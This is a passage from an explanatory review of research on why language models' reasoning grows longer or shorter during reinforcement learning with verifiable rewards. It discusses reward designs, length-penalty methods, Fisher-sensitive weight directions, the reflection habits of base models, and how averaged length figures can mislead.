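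$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)$$

This works even for proofs and open-ended answers, which a program can't easily check. The logarithm matters when the probability is small. Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log-probability reward but only about 0.01 to a reward equal to the probability.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter chat models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, on both kinds of task. On mathematics with short answers, the log-probability reward first shortened the reasoning, but its length later recovered. On proofs, the reasoning fell to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and stayed there. Llama's fell from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. The models then answered almost directly and predicted the reference proofs about as well as models fine-tuned on those proofs without any reasoning.

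To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained models write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems. Within a problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely. On proofs, pooling all the problems hid this pattern and produced a slightly positive correlation. Length changed in the direction of the within-problem correlation rather than the pooled one, as the Price equation implies. The pattern did not appear when the reward was the plain probability, and on mathematics that reward caused no early drop in length.

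The untrained models also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after their own reasoning. The researchers tried to correct this by first training the model to predict answers that followed its reasoning. After this warm start, reasoning on proofs still shrank, but it tended to settle at 100 to 200 tokens. This supports the idea that reasoning initially made the answer harder to predict, though that effect doesn't explain the whole decline in length.

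Penalizing short reasoning, or keeping the model closer to its starting point, preserved the reasoning's length but made the reference answers less likely. With the warm start, the model still only matched direct fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, and mention another study in which much longer training with a related reward eventually beat fine-tuning.

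A reward for correct answers also affected the two models differently on short-answer mathematics. On the MATH dataset, Qwen's reasoning grew from 222 tokens to 452, while Llama's stayed at about 320, although accuracy more than doubled in both. Both models had the same reward and problems, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

### Testing whether the extra tokens were needed

Methods that shorten answers can test whether the extra length is needed for accuracy. If a model trained to be brief is as accurate as one trained normally, the extra tokens were unnecessary.

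GFPO, the method that trains only on selected responses, provides one such test. Besides keeping the shortest responses, Shrivastava and colleagues tried keeping those with the most reward per token, which removed 71% to 85% of the growth in length across five benchmarks:

| Accuracy / average tokens | Before training | GRPO | GFPO, reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.2% / 10,900 | 72.4% / 14,800 | 69.5% / 12,000 |
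| GPQA | 67.0% / 6,600 | 67.5% / 10,700 | 68.5% / 7,500 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.7% / 10,300 | 56.7% / 13,900 | 57.0% / 11,000 |

The differences in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO were not statistically significant. GRPO's extra tokens were clearly of little use on LiveCodeBench and GPQA. The result on AIME 2025 is less certain, because GFPO scored 2.9 points lower there and a test on so few problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

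Shrivastava and colleagues had another language model label the sentences in the AIME 2025 responses by function. GRPO had lengthened the parts that develop a solution from 6,500 tokens to 8,300, and the parts that check it from 1,900 to 3,100. Training on the shortest 8 of 24 responses reduced these to 6,600 and 2,300. In one example, the GRPO model computed the area of the same triangle six times, and a GFPO model once. So some of the unnecessary text was checking, which is supposed to make longer reasoning worthwhile.

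The test is harder to interpret because the successful GFPO versions sampled 16 or 24 responses per problem, while the GRPO model learned from 8. When GFPO sampled 8 and kept the shortest 6, it removed only 2% to 12% of the growth in length on AIME and GPQA. By sampling more responses, GFPO may have found solutions that GRPO found by writing longer ones.

Li, Lou and colleagues shorten answers through the reward instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies each reward by

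$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33. A correct answer of average length earns 0.75, one twice as long earns 0.60, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. If the reward simply subtracted a penalty for length, a wrong answer could gain by being short. When they tried penalties of that kind, responses shortened quickly and task performance fell at every strength they tested.

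R1-Distill-7B trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using an average of 7,923 tokens, while the same model trained with GRPO scored 57.1% using 11,079. On MATH500, GR³ scored 94.0% with 1,764 tokens, and GRPO scored 92.1% with 5,006. On LiveCodeBench, GR³ used about a third fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 0.8 points lower. On these mathematics problems, at least, the model could do without a large share of GRPO's tokens, both during training and afterward.

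These experiments are much weaker evidence of why the answers grew longer. A penalty for long answers counteracts growth whether that growth comes from the loss formula, penalties for wrong answers or a tendency of the starting model. The extra tokens could even have helped the model find answers under GRPO and become unnecessary once a different reward led it to a more direct method.

Both tests also started from models that were already writing thousands of tokens, so they can't show whether a base model could have improved as much without writing more.

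## Reasoning habits already present in the starting model

Rewards can only reinforce behavior that a model already sometimes shows. If a base model occasionally checks its work or starts again after a mistake, training may lengthen its answers just by making it do so more often. If this is right, how much answers grow depends mainly on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

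### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already reflected on its work. Liu and colleagues asked it 500 questions from the MATH dataset, and some of its answers included "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" or a decision to check the problem again. Reflection is hard to count because a model trying one value after another may write "check again" without rethinking anything. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a question only if both a keyword search and a second language model found reflection in the responses. By this measure, nearly all the base models they tested reflected on some questions.

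R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but on nearly half of the questions that prompted reflection, its reflective responses were no more accurate than its other responses to the same question. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, since a model may reflect mostly when its reasoning is already going wrong.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, looked for the same ability during pretraining. The researchers gave 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, wrong solutions followed by the word "Wait,". They tested each version on six sets of problems, and in 154 of the 240 combinations, the model corrected at least one of its own mistakes. One correction is an easy standard to meet, and the prompt supplied the cue to reflect. Reflection is much rarer without a cue. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it in only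 about 0.6% of a pretrained model's attempts at MATH500.

A habit that rare can still become common. If each round of training doubled the odds of reflecting, as it did the odds of a long answer in the parity task, a habit that began in 0.6% of responses would appear in more than half of them after eight rounds.

Training can strengthen an existing habit much more easily than it can create one from nothing. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not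 replace it.

In OLMo-3, a later model from the same family as OLMo-2, the word "wait" was rare throughout main pretraining. Its frequency jumped to 4 uses per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the developers added worked reasoning to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised the frequency from 4.9 to 12.4. These counts don't measure reflection directly, because a model can reflect without using this word. But they suggest that training data usually introduces the habit and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthens it.

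### Why a habit can spread without earning more

Reflection tends to make answers longer, and longer answers to a given problem are often less likely to be correct. *Steepest Paths First* offers an explanation of how training could spread reflection anyway. Its main experiments use GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length. A "no-think" prompt inserts an empty thinking section so that the model goes straight to its solution. With this prompt, the model's answers to MATH problems averaged 585 tokens before training. Training raised the average above 2,000 tokens, even though longer answers to the same problem were slightly less likely to be correct.

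The explanation starts from the fact that some changes to a model's weights affect its output far more than others. Let $G(o)$ be the gradient of the log probability of response $o$ with respect to the weights. If the weights move along a direction $v$, the log probability of the response changes at the rate $s_v(o)=v^\top G(o)$. The Fisher information of that direction is the average square of this rate:

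$$\mu_v=\mathbb{E}\big[s_v(o)^2\big]$$

The larger $\mu_v$ is, the more a step of a given size along $v$ changes the model's behaviour, and when $\mu_v$ is close to zero, even a fairly large step changes little.

Moving along $v$ changes the expected reward at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(s_v,r)$ and the expected log length at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(s_v,\log L)$, where both covariances compare responses to the same problem. Gradient training moves the weights along $v$ in proportion to the effect on reward. The resulting change in length is therefore proportional to the product of the two rates. Dividing $s_v$ by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\mu_v}$, gives a quantity $\phi_v$ with a variance of 1, and the product becomes

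$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_v,r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_v,\log L)=\mu_v\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_v,r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_v,\log L)$$

Sensitivity counts twice, because the weights move further along a sensitive direction and each unit of movement also has more effect on length.

The researchers apply this to a set of directions $v_k$ whose $\phi_k$ are uncorrelated. Writing $r_k$ and $\ell_k$ for the covariances of $\phi_k$ with reward and log length, they get

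$$\text{change in log length}\propto\sum_k\mu_k r_k\ell_k,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\log L,r)=\sum_k r_k\ell_k+\text{remainder}$$

The remainder comes from differences in length and reward that no small change to the weights can reproduce. Every direction counts equally in the covariance, but training multiplies each one by its sensitivity.

For example, suppose one direction has $\mu=50$ and contributes +0.002 to the covariance, and all the others have $\mu=1$ and together contribute −0.006. Ignoring the remainder, the covariance is −0.004, so longer answers get slightly lower rewards on average. But the change in length is proportional to 50 × 0.002 − 0.006 = +0.094, so answers get longer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the largest $\mu$ was 10 to 100 times that of ordinary directions.

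This is compatible with the Price equation, which allows an update to favour long responses for reasons other than their own reward.

### Three predictions

The researchers used the untrained model to calculate the expected change in length in three settings, all with Qwen3-0.6B, then compared it with the actual change under GRPO. Where the table gives two covariances, each comes from a separate half of the problems.

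| Setting | Covariance of log length and reward | Predicted change | Observed change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, no-think prompt | −0.0042 | Longer | 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
| Logic puzzles | −0.0026 / −0.0056 | Longer | 3.2 times as long |
| MATH, direct answer, 32-token cap | −0.0070 / −0.0063 | Shorter | 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

The formula correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter in all three settings, whereas the covariance alone would have predicted shorter answers in every one. But random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The result with the 32-token cap is also the least surprising, because about 77% of answers hit that cap before training, and the model had to shorten those answers to earn any reward.

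The calculation offers a reason for the reversal. With the ordinary token cap, the direction that lengthens reasoning had about 8 times the Fisher information of the direction that controls answer formatting. With the direct-answer prompt and the 32-token cap, the formatting direction had about 60 times as much as the reasoning direction. Since the prompt and the cap changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

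A bigger problem is that the first real GRPO update slightly shortened answers. When the researchers replayed the update, the most sensitive directions increased length, but the rest of the update reduced it about twice as strongly. This is partly because the optimizer, AdamW, rescales the update to each weight, which weakens directions concentrated in a few weights, as the sensitive ones are. Even before that rescaling, the GRPO gradient slightly reduced length.

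The researchers argue that the sensitive directions dominate over many steps because updates along them keep pointing the same way, while updates along other directions partly cancel. The movement of the weights fits this explanation. In one run, the model had covered about 70% of its eventual distance along the most sensitive direction by step 20. But the formula describes a single idealized step, so its success in predicting whole runs depends on updates accumulating in a way it doesn't model.

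### One shift of the weights

Moving the model's weights along the most sensitive direction, without any reinforcement learning, makes reflective words more likely and makes both the boxed final answer and the end token less likely. This direction was estimated from the model's own responses, with no correct answers or rewards. Estimates from two separate halves of the problems had almost identical effects on token probabilities. Half of the direction's squared length lies in roughly 6,000 of the model's 596 million weights.

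A single shift in the weights raised accuracy on held-out MATH problems from 44.0% to 57.8% and made responses 4.2 times as long. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. The procedure wasn't entirely independent of training, because the researchers matched the size of the shift to how far 40 steps of GRPO had moved the weights along the same direction. Doubling the shift reduced accuracy on the development problems to 36.7%, below its starting point, and 60% of responses reached the 8,192-token evaluation limit.

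This is good evidence that the model already had a way of reasoning that the no-think prompt suppressed, because a change to so few weights, chosen without any correct answers, is unlikely to have taught it mathematics.

Writing more made the model more accurate, even though the covariance of length and reward was negative.

But the extra tokens have to come in the right place. For comparison, the researchers made the end token less likely while the model was generating, without changing its weights. These results use a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the shift's gain is smaller than before:

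| Change | Accuracy | Tokens before first boxed answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 563 | 26 |
| Weight shift | 56.8% | 1,211 | 21 |
| End token less likely | 44.8% | 621 | 725 |
| End token much less likely | 44.9% | 809 | 2,871 |

The weight shift delayed the answer, giving the model more room to work it out. Blocking the end token mostly made the model repeat itself after it had answered. With the stronger block, it averaged almost 12 boxed answers per response, and accuracy didn't improve.

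This complicates the explanation based on failed answers, in which training makes the model less likely to stop and so gives it a chance to correct itself. Being less likely to stop did not help Qwen3-0.6B unless the model also became slower to commit to an answer. A model that more often checks its finished work might benefit more.

A shift along another sensitive direction nearly doubled response length, to 1,146 tokens, but raised accuracy by only about half a point.

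### Splitting the effect of training

To find out how much of GRPO's effect came from the sensitive directions, the researchers combined the top three from each half of the problems into a set of six. They then split the change in the weights after 40 steps into the part within these six directions and everything else, and tested each part separately. They did this for three training runs. The table gives average accuracy and the range of average lengths:

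| Weights | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | 577–586 |
| After GRPO | 70.4% | 2,395–2,964 |
| Six directions only | 59.7% | 2,347–3,626 |
| Everything else only | 51.5% | 699–970 |
| Both parts recombined | 69.7% | 2,397–3,032 |

The six directions alone produced 15.7 of the 26.4 points gained in accuracy, about 60%, and nearly all the growth in length. Everything else produced 7.5 points by itself, with a modest increase in length. Added to the six directions, it raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.7 points, depending on the run. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding part from a run with shuffled rewards, accuracy fell below that of the six directions alone. So this part of the improvement depended on learning from correct rewards.

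Rounding nearly hid that result. The model generates text with weights stored in a coarse 16-bit format, which can erase small changes spread over many weights. Simply subtracting the six directions before rounding removed too much, and accuracy on the development problems was 45.7%, almost the same as before training. With the rounding error corrected, it was 53.8%. Without that correction, the researchers might have concluded that training only brought out a habit the model already had.

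The two parts also behaved differently on other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the six directions nearly tripled response length and lowered the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 13.9% to 8.2%. The other part raised this share to 20.8% without lengthening responses. The six directions seem to make answers longer in general, whether or not a task calls for it. These tests used only one training run.

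### Damping and locking the sensitive directions

If sensitivity causes the growth in length, making training less responsive to it should keep answers shorter. The researchers first tested this in a calculation. They replaced the ordinary gradient $g$ with a damped version,

$$(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g$$

where $F$ is the matrix of Fisher information for all directions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This roughly cancels the extra weight that sensitive directions get. For an update that changes the model's output by the same overall amount, damping removed 85% to 87% of the predicted growth in log length and kept 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy.

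Those figures are for the first small step from the untrained model. The trade-off was worse in actual training, where the researchers used a simpler form of damping that shrank the part of each gradient lying in the six directions. Cutting that part to a quarter reduced the final length from 2,448 tokens to 2,258 and accuracy from 69.3% to 67.3%. Cutting it to a tenth made responses 20% to 50% shorter but lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

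They also locked the six directions completely by moving the weights back after every update. Accuracy still rose by 15.6 points, and responses grew to between 1,070 and 2,320 tokens, about two to four times their original length.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. If answers grew only because a few directions were unusually sensitive, locking those directions should have prevented most of the growth. The researchers suggest that training produced the same habit through other, less sensitive directions. That is plausible, since a network can produce similar text in many ways. But it also suggests that longer answers helped earn rewards. Under the no-think prompt, the model solved more problems when it took longer to reach an answer, so rewarding correctness encouraged longer answers, whichever directions produced them.

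The sensitive directions may therefore explain how length grew so quickly better than they explain why it grew at all.

### What changed after step 20

Most of the growth happened in the first 20 steps. In one run, average length rose from 585 tokens to 991 at step 10 and 2,449 at step 20, then leveled off and was 2,505 at step 100. Accuracy on the development problems continued to rise, from 66.6% at step 20 to 74.5% at step 100. In the other two runs, responses kept growing until around step 40 or 60, then shortened to about 2,100 and 1,600 tokens.

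The researchers tested whether different problems were still changing the weights in the same direction. They divided the problems into eight sets and measured how much of the reward gradient the sets shared. The shared part fell from 11–22% at step 10 to less than 4% at step 20. The early pressure towards longer answers was common to many problems, and by step 20 it had mostly disappeared.

The token cap may have helped to stop it. Between steps 10 and 20, the share of responses hitting the 4,096-token training cap rose from at most 4% to between 15% and 22%. But shifting the step-20 models further along the most sensitive direction added at most about one point of accuracy, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so they had little left to gain from it. Separating the two causes would require another training run with a higher cap.

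Later training improved the model's ability to recover from errors more than the shift in weights did. The researchers gave the model partial solutions with one digit altered and measured how often it still reached the right answer. The untrained model did so 8.8% of the time. Shifting its weights raised this to 17.9% at best, whereas 100 steps of GRPO raised it to between 43% and 53%. In one run, the changes made after step 20 outside the six directions shortened responses by 25% and improved both accuracy and recovery from errors.

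### A prompt that holds the model back

These results come mostly from a very small model that the researchers had, in effect, told not to think. Restoring its normal thinking prompt and raising the token limit increased accuracy on the development problems from 45.5% to 71.4% without any training. Forty steps of GRPO under the no-think prompt raised accuracy only to about 70%. Much of the apparent learning therefore recovered an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

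When the researchers trained the same model with its normal thinking prompt, its answers got shorter. On the harder MATH problems, average length fell from 6,407 to 5,673 tokens over 100 steps, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.9%. The reward was still for correct answers, but this time the model had no suppressed habit for training to bring back.

The model could also produce many correct solutions before training. The untrained model solved 92.8% of the harder problems at least once when it was allowed to think and given 256 attempts at each. The model trained with the normal prompt solved 92.4%, and the one trained with the no-think prompt solved 93.2% when allowed to think. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the same pattern in other research, where trained models do better when given a few attempts, but base models often catch up when given many. In these cases, training mostly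 makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find.

Responses grew much less when the starting prompt suppressed less reasoning. Training barely changed the average response length of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no separate thinking mode. In that model, the six sensitive directions added 1.3 to 2.4 points of accuracy on held-out problems, and everything else added 3.3 to 4.4. In Qwen3-8B, responses grew from 792 to 885 tokens, even with the no-think prompt.

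Applying the theory directly to R1-Zero is therefore risky. DeepSeek started from a base model and used a prompt that asked for reasoning, and the model's answers kept growing for thousands of steps. If training brings out an existing habit in the first 20 steps, that could explain a quick early rise in length, but the later growth would need either a series of such changes or another cause.

### Qwen, Llama and prompt templates

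Researchers have often found that Qwen models improve more than Llama models under RLVR and develop longer reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, links such differences to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Base models that already had these habits gained from reinforcement learning, while those that lacked them struggled to benefit.

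*Steepest Paths First* adds a possible mechanism. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a direction about as sensitive as the top one in Qwen3-0.6B, but it mainly controls whether the model puts its answer in a box. The table shows the best result in each model from shifting the weights along its most sensitive direction:

| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Average tokens, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% / 87.4% | 820 / 1,436 |
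| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0% / 81.3% | 1,115 / 1,849 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 11.3% / 14.8% | 752 / 573 |

The small Llama model did better when shifted towards shorter answers in the right format. The opposite shift lengthened its responses to 3,043 tokens and cut accuracy to 3.5%. GRPO strengthened the same habit of short, correctly formatted answers, raising the share of boxed answers from about half to 99.8% and shortening responses to around 500 tokens. Accuracy then stalled near 30%, and matching the learning rate to Qwen's made no difference.

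R1-Distill-Llama-8B belongs to the same model family but has learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, and its most sensitive direction lengthens reasoning. This suggests that the habit matters more than the architecture, but one of the two Llama models is eight times the size of the other, which could also explain the difference. The gains in the table are probably a little high because the researchers chose the best shift size using the same problems they report.

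Extra pretraining on relevant text can increase how much a Llama model gains from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO raised the original Llama-3.2-3B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical text, the same model improved from 6.0% to 14.8%. But Dr. GRPO greatly reduced the growth in answer length after this pretraining, so preparing a model to learn from reinforcement learning is evidently different from preparing it to write longer answers.

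The prompt template, the fixed text that developers put around each question, can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% on the five benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template from R1-Zero. They suspect that its pretraining data included questions followed directly by answers, so any template makes the prompt less like that data. After training on suitable questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached about 40% with any of the three options. A poor template therefore exaggerates the benefit of training, because part of the improvement is only the recovery of accuracy that the template had lowered.

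*Steepest Paths First* explains this sensitivity by which habit the untrained model's outputs respond to most strongly under a given prompt and token cap, and by how much the prompt suppresses that habit. Templates that suppress reasoning leave more room for accuracy and length to increase sharply.

### Habits that training removes

A reasoning habit in the starting model doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will lengthen its answers. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", and the model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO training, the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response had shrunk from 2,466 to 767 tokens.

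The token cap partly caused the shorter responses, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward. But "wait" also disappeared from finished responses when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192, so the cap doesn't explain why the model stopped using the word. With so few examples, the model may have learned to write "wait" without learning to do anything useful after it.

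Reinforcement learning can increase or decrease even a habit that came from large-scale training. The OLMo-3 developers' training recipe raised their base model's use of "wait" to 1.58 times its original rate after 400 steps. Kou and colleagues' version of GRPO, which had no divergence penalty, lowered it to 0.81 times the original rate in the same base model. Knowing that a base model reflects is therefore not enough to predict that training will make it reflect or write more.

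## Accuracy gains without longer answers

Of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate without writing longer answers. Other researchers have seen the same in models that write code, answer questions about images or carry out tasks in several turns. These results count against an explanation of why answers get longer only if it predicted longer answers in those conditions, so it matters why length stayed flat or fell.

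### Starting answers that never finished

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CODEREASONER*, trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder to predict either a short Python program's output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and then used GRPO with a reward of 2 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. During GRPO, responses got shorter while the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, so the share of right answers rose from 30% to 90%.

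The fine-tuning had made the responses too long. The model had learned to recheck its own work, as QwQ does, but had not learned when to stop. Sometimes it alternated between two options indefinitely. On one test of finding inputs, fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.0% to 45.6%, and GRPO then raised it to 86.3%. The share of responses that hit the 4,096-token cap fell from about 35% at the start of GRPO to about 5% at the end.

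If every response that hit the length cap was wrong, finishing more often accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the 60-point gain in accuracy. Under that assumption, the model got 46% of its finished responses right at the start of training and 95% at the end. Finishing more often at the original success rate would have raised overall accuracy from 30% to only 44%. If the success rate had improved first, finishing more often would have added the last 28 points. The rest of the gain came from the model getting much better at the task, even as it wrote less.

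Plesner and colleagues trained models to write small Python programs, scoring each response by the share of unit tests its program passed, or −0.25 if it had no code block. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900, and GLM4-9B's from 0.609 to 0.905, while the median length of both models' responses fell. Responses early in training often revisited the same reasoning, with paragraphs that began "But wait" or "Alternatively", and ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

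Qwen3-8B also started from an artificially low score, because the training software wrapped each problem in tags that confused the model. Some of the improvement was therefore in finishing and presenting an answer, though Plesner and colleagues did not measure how much.

Other runs inverted all the test results for a problem 10% of the time, and median length fell similarly. Inverting a tenth of the groups reduces the average advantage to 80% of its size without changing its direction, and the penalty for a missing code block stayed accurate, so training still favored finishing the answer.

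### Rambling and unreliable starting models

Qwen's mathematics models also tend to shorten their answers. In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on 8,552 competition problems using Dr. GRPO. Average length fell from about 1,100 tokens to about 650 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 600 for the 7-billion one. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 21.9% to 70.0% for the smaller model and from 30.2% to 79.9% for the larger one.

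These gains look larger than they are. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.2% when the software drew each token at random, but 50.0% when it always took the most probable one. Zeng and colleagues also used the most probable token, with a different setup, and got 63.6% from the same untrained model. Their trained version reached 80.2%, almost the same as Chung and Du's. The improvement is therefore about 50 points from the 30.2% baseline, but only 17 from the 63.6% baseline. Much of the gain came from making the model reliably produce solutions it could already find, which doesn't require longer answers.

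Wu (2025) studied the unnecessary text in responses from Qwen2.5-3B, a general model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math, by counting the tokens after the boxed final answer. Test scores stopped improving before step 30 of a 93-step run, but the text after the answer kept shrinking. Most of it came from a few extremely long responses, which became rarer. Responses containing code had more of this text, and they also became rarer. Qwen2.5-Math's answers may have become shorter in the same way, though Chung and Du's averages aren't enough to confirm this.

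It is not obvious why training would remove this text, since GRPO gives every token of a correct response the same credit, including any after the answer. Rambling should disappear only if rambling responses are wrong more often, or if rambling tends to occur with something else that training removes because it is associated with wrong answers. That could be writing code, since the model can write a program but can't run it to get the result.

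*Beyond Markovian* (2025) found shorter answers on most benchmarks for both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, under every algorithm it tried. It attributes the decline to self-checking and backtracking being mostly stylistic and doing little to improve the answers. In a separate experiment, length fell while training pruned overlong reasoning, then rose again as the model learned to combine strategies, so a run that ended early would have shown only the fall.

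Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers do sometimes get longer during training. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), they stayed about the same length under a variant of GRPO but grew steadily under the paper's own training method.

### Problems that need few steps

Longer answers earn little extra reward on some tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the reward rose while answer length fluctuated and ended where it began. The researchers take this as a good sign because a model can score higher on questions about images by listing more candidate answers, without recognizing the images' contents any better.

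Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems each, which differed in difficulty. Its responses got longer on the harder sets and shorter on the easiest, which combined grade-school problems with the lowest level of MATH. Accuracy also improved less when the training problems were easier.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B as an agent for educational tasks. Over 250 GRPO updates, its success rate on the training tasks rose from 44.5% to 94.5%, while its average response per turn fell from 738 tokens to 308. Total tokens per task would still have risen if the model took more than 2.4 times as many turns as before. The trained model also used 17% to 39% fewer output tokens on seven of eight benchmarks it had not trained on, without a clear loss of accuracy. On tests of calling software functions, its score rose from 50.9% to 54.5%.

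The tasks may have needed less reasoning than the model was giving them. Or a model this capable may have already learned to reason at length, so training could only cut the unnecessary part. The lengths and scores are consistent with both explanations.

### No habit to bring out, or none left

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several kinds of reward. The base model averaged 466 tokens on MATH500, and every trained version averaged between 433 and 557. On one of the paper's tests, training with a mathematics verifier raised single-attempt accuracy from 7.7% to 14.3%.

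Nohara and colleagues trained the same base model until its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024, so the short answers on MATH500 don't show that the model had no tendency toward long reasoning for training to bring out. AIME is harder than MATH500, which accounts for some of the gap, but hardly for a factor of more than 20. Answer length evidently depends on the training problems and settings as well as the starting model.

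Zeng and colleagues have better evidence that checking and backtracking matter, because they changed how often a model did them. With ordinary training, Mistral-Small-24B's responses grew longer, and the share that checked or backtracked rose from almost none to about half. They then repeated the training after fine-tuning the model on about 15,000 short worked solutions. The fine-tuned model started out more accurate, but its length and accuracy levelled off lower than with ordinary training, and it checked its work less often. Longer fine-tuning lowered these limits further.

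In other runs, the useful lengthening has already happened. In *Steepest Paths First*, most of the growth in the model's answer length was over by step 20, but its accuracy kept improving. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models whose answers got shorter in *Beyond Markovian*, had learned long reasoning by imitation before reinforcement learning began.

Short answers can also be a sign that training went badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran GRPO five times on MiniCPM5-2B-Base, with different samples of problems. Two of the trained models averaged 652 and 831 tokens, and they had the lowest scores of the five. The paper's own method gives more of the credit for success, and less of the blame for failure, to tokens where the model was less certain. It raised average length from 1,208 tokens to 3,275 and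 average accuracy from 29.4% to 36.0%. Across all ten runs, length and accuracy correlated at 0.87. The experiments don't show whether the extra length or the better-placed credit produced the gain, but they do show that a model can improve with short answers and still learn less than it could have.

### What a flat average can hide

Average length can stay the same while the lengths of correct and wrong answers change a great deal. Suppose correct answers average 500 tokens throughout training, and wrong ones grow from 1,000 to 2,000 as accuracy rises from 40% to 80%:

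| | Accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 500 | 1,000 | 800 |
| After | 80% | 500 | 2,000 | 800 |

The wrong answers have doubled in length, but their share has fallen from 60% to 20%, so the overall average hasn't moved.

Something similar happened to Qwen2.5-1.5B in *RL in Name Only?*. Under GRPO, its correct answers stayed about the same length, while its wrong answers became longer but less frequent. In this case, the added length outweighed the drop in number, and the wrong answers were the main reason the average length rose.

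A few extreme responses can also make the mean misleading. Suppose 95 responses have 600 tokens and five have 3,000, so the mean is 720 and the median 600. If training cuts the five to 600 tokens and lengthens the rest to 650, the mean falls to about 648, although nearly every response has grown. The median rises to 650. Wu's runs had a few such responses, so a falling mean there is weak evidence about the typical answer. Plesner and colleagues report medians, which avoid this problem but would not reveal a growing minority of very long failures.

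Zeng and colleagues also track the share of responses that hit the length limit and the average length of those that stop by themselves. For most of their models, less than 5% of responses hit the limit while the average length of the rest rose, so the growth didn't come just from responses that ran on until they were cut off. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that average stayed about the same. The average includes a long response only once the model learns to finish it, so it can rise even if responses overall aren't getting longer.

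The measured change in length also depends on when in training it is measured. In *GeometryZero* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter models' answers to geometry problems quickly grew longer, then shortened, then grew again. The researchers suggest that the models first learned to write out their thoughts, then dropped what was redundant, and later attempted more complex reasoning. Comparing only the start of training with the lowest point would miss both rises. With GRPO, the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers fell and never recovered.

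### Longer answers that are no better

Length can also grow while accuracy stalls. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on hard MATH problems, the model rarely found a correct answer, and its responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Training on the same problems improved Qwen2.5-7B.

A strict format rule similarly harmed Llama-3.1-8B. Zeng and colleagues gave responses a reward of −1 if they didn't put the answer in the required form. The model's responses lengthened rapidly early in training, but its accuracy didn't improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but under the same rule it later lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter.

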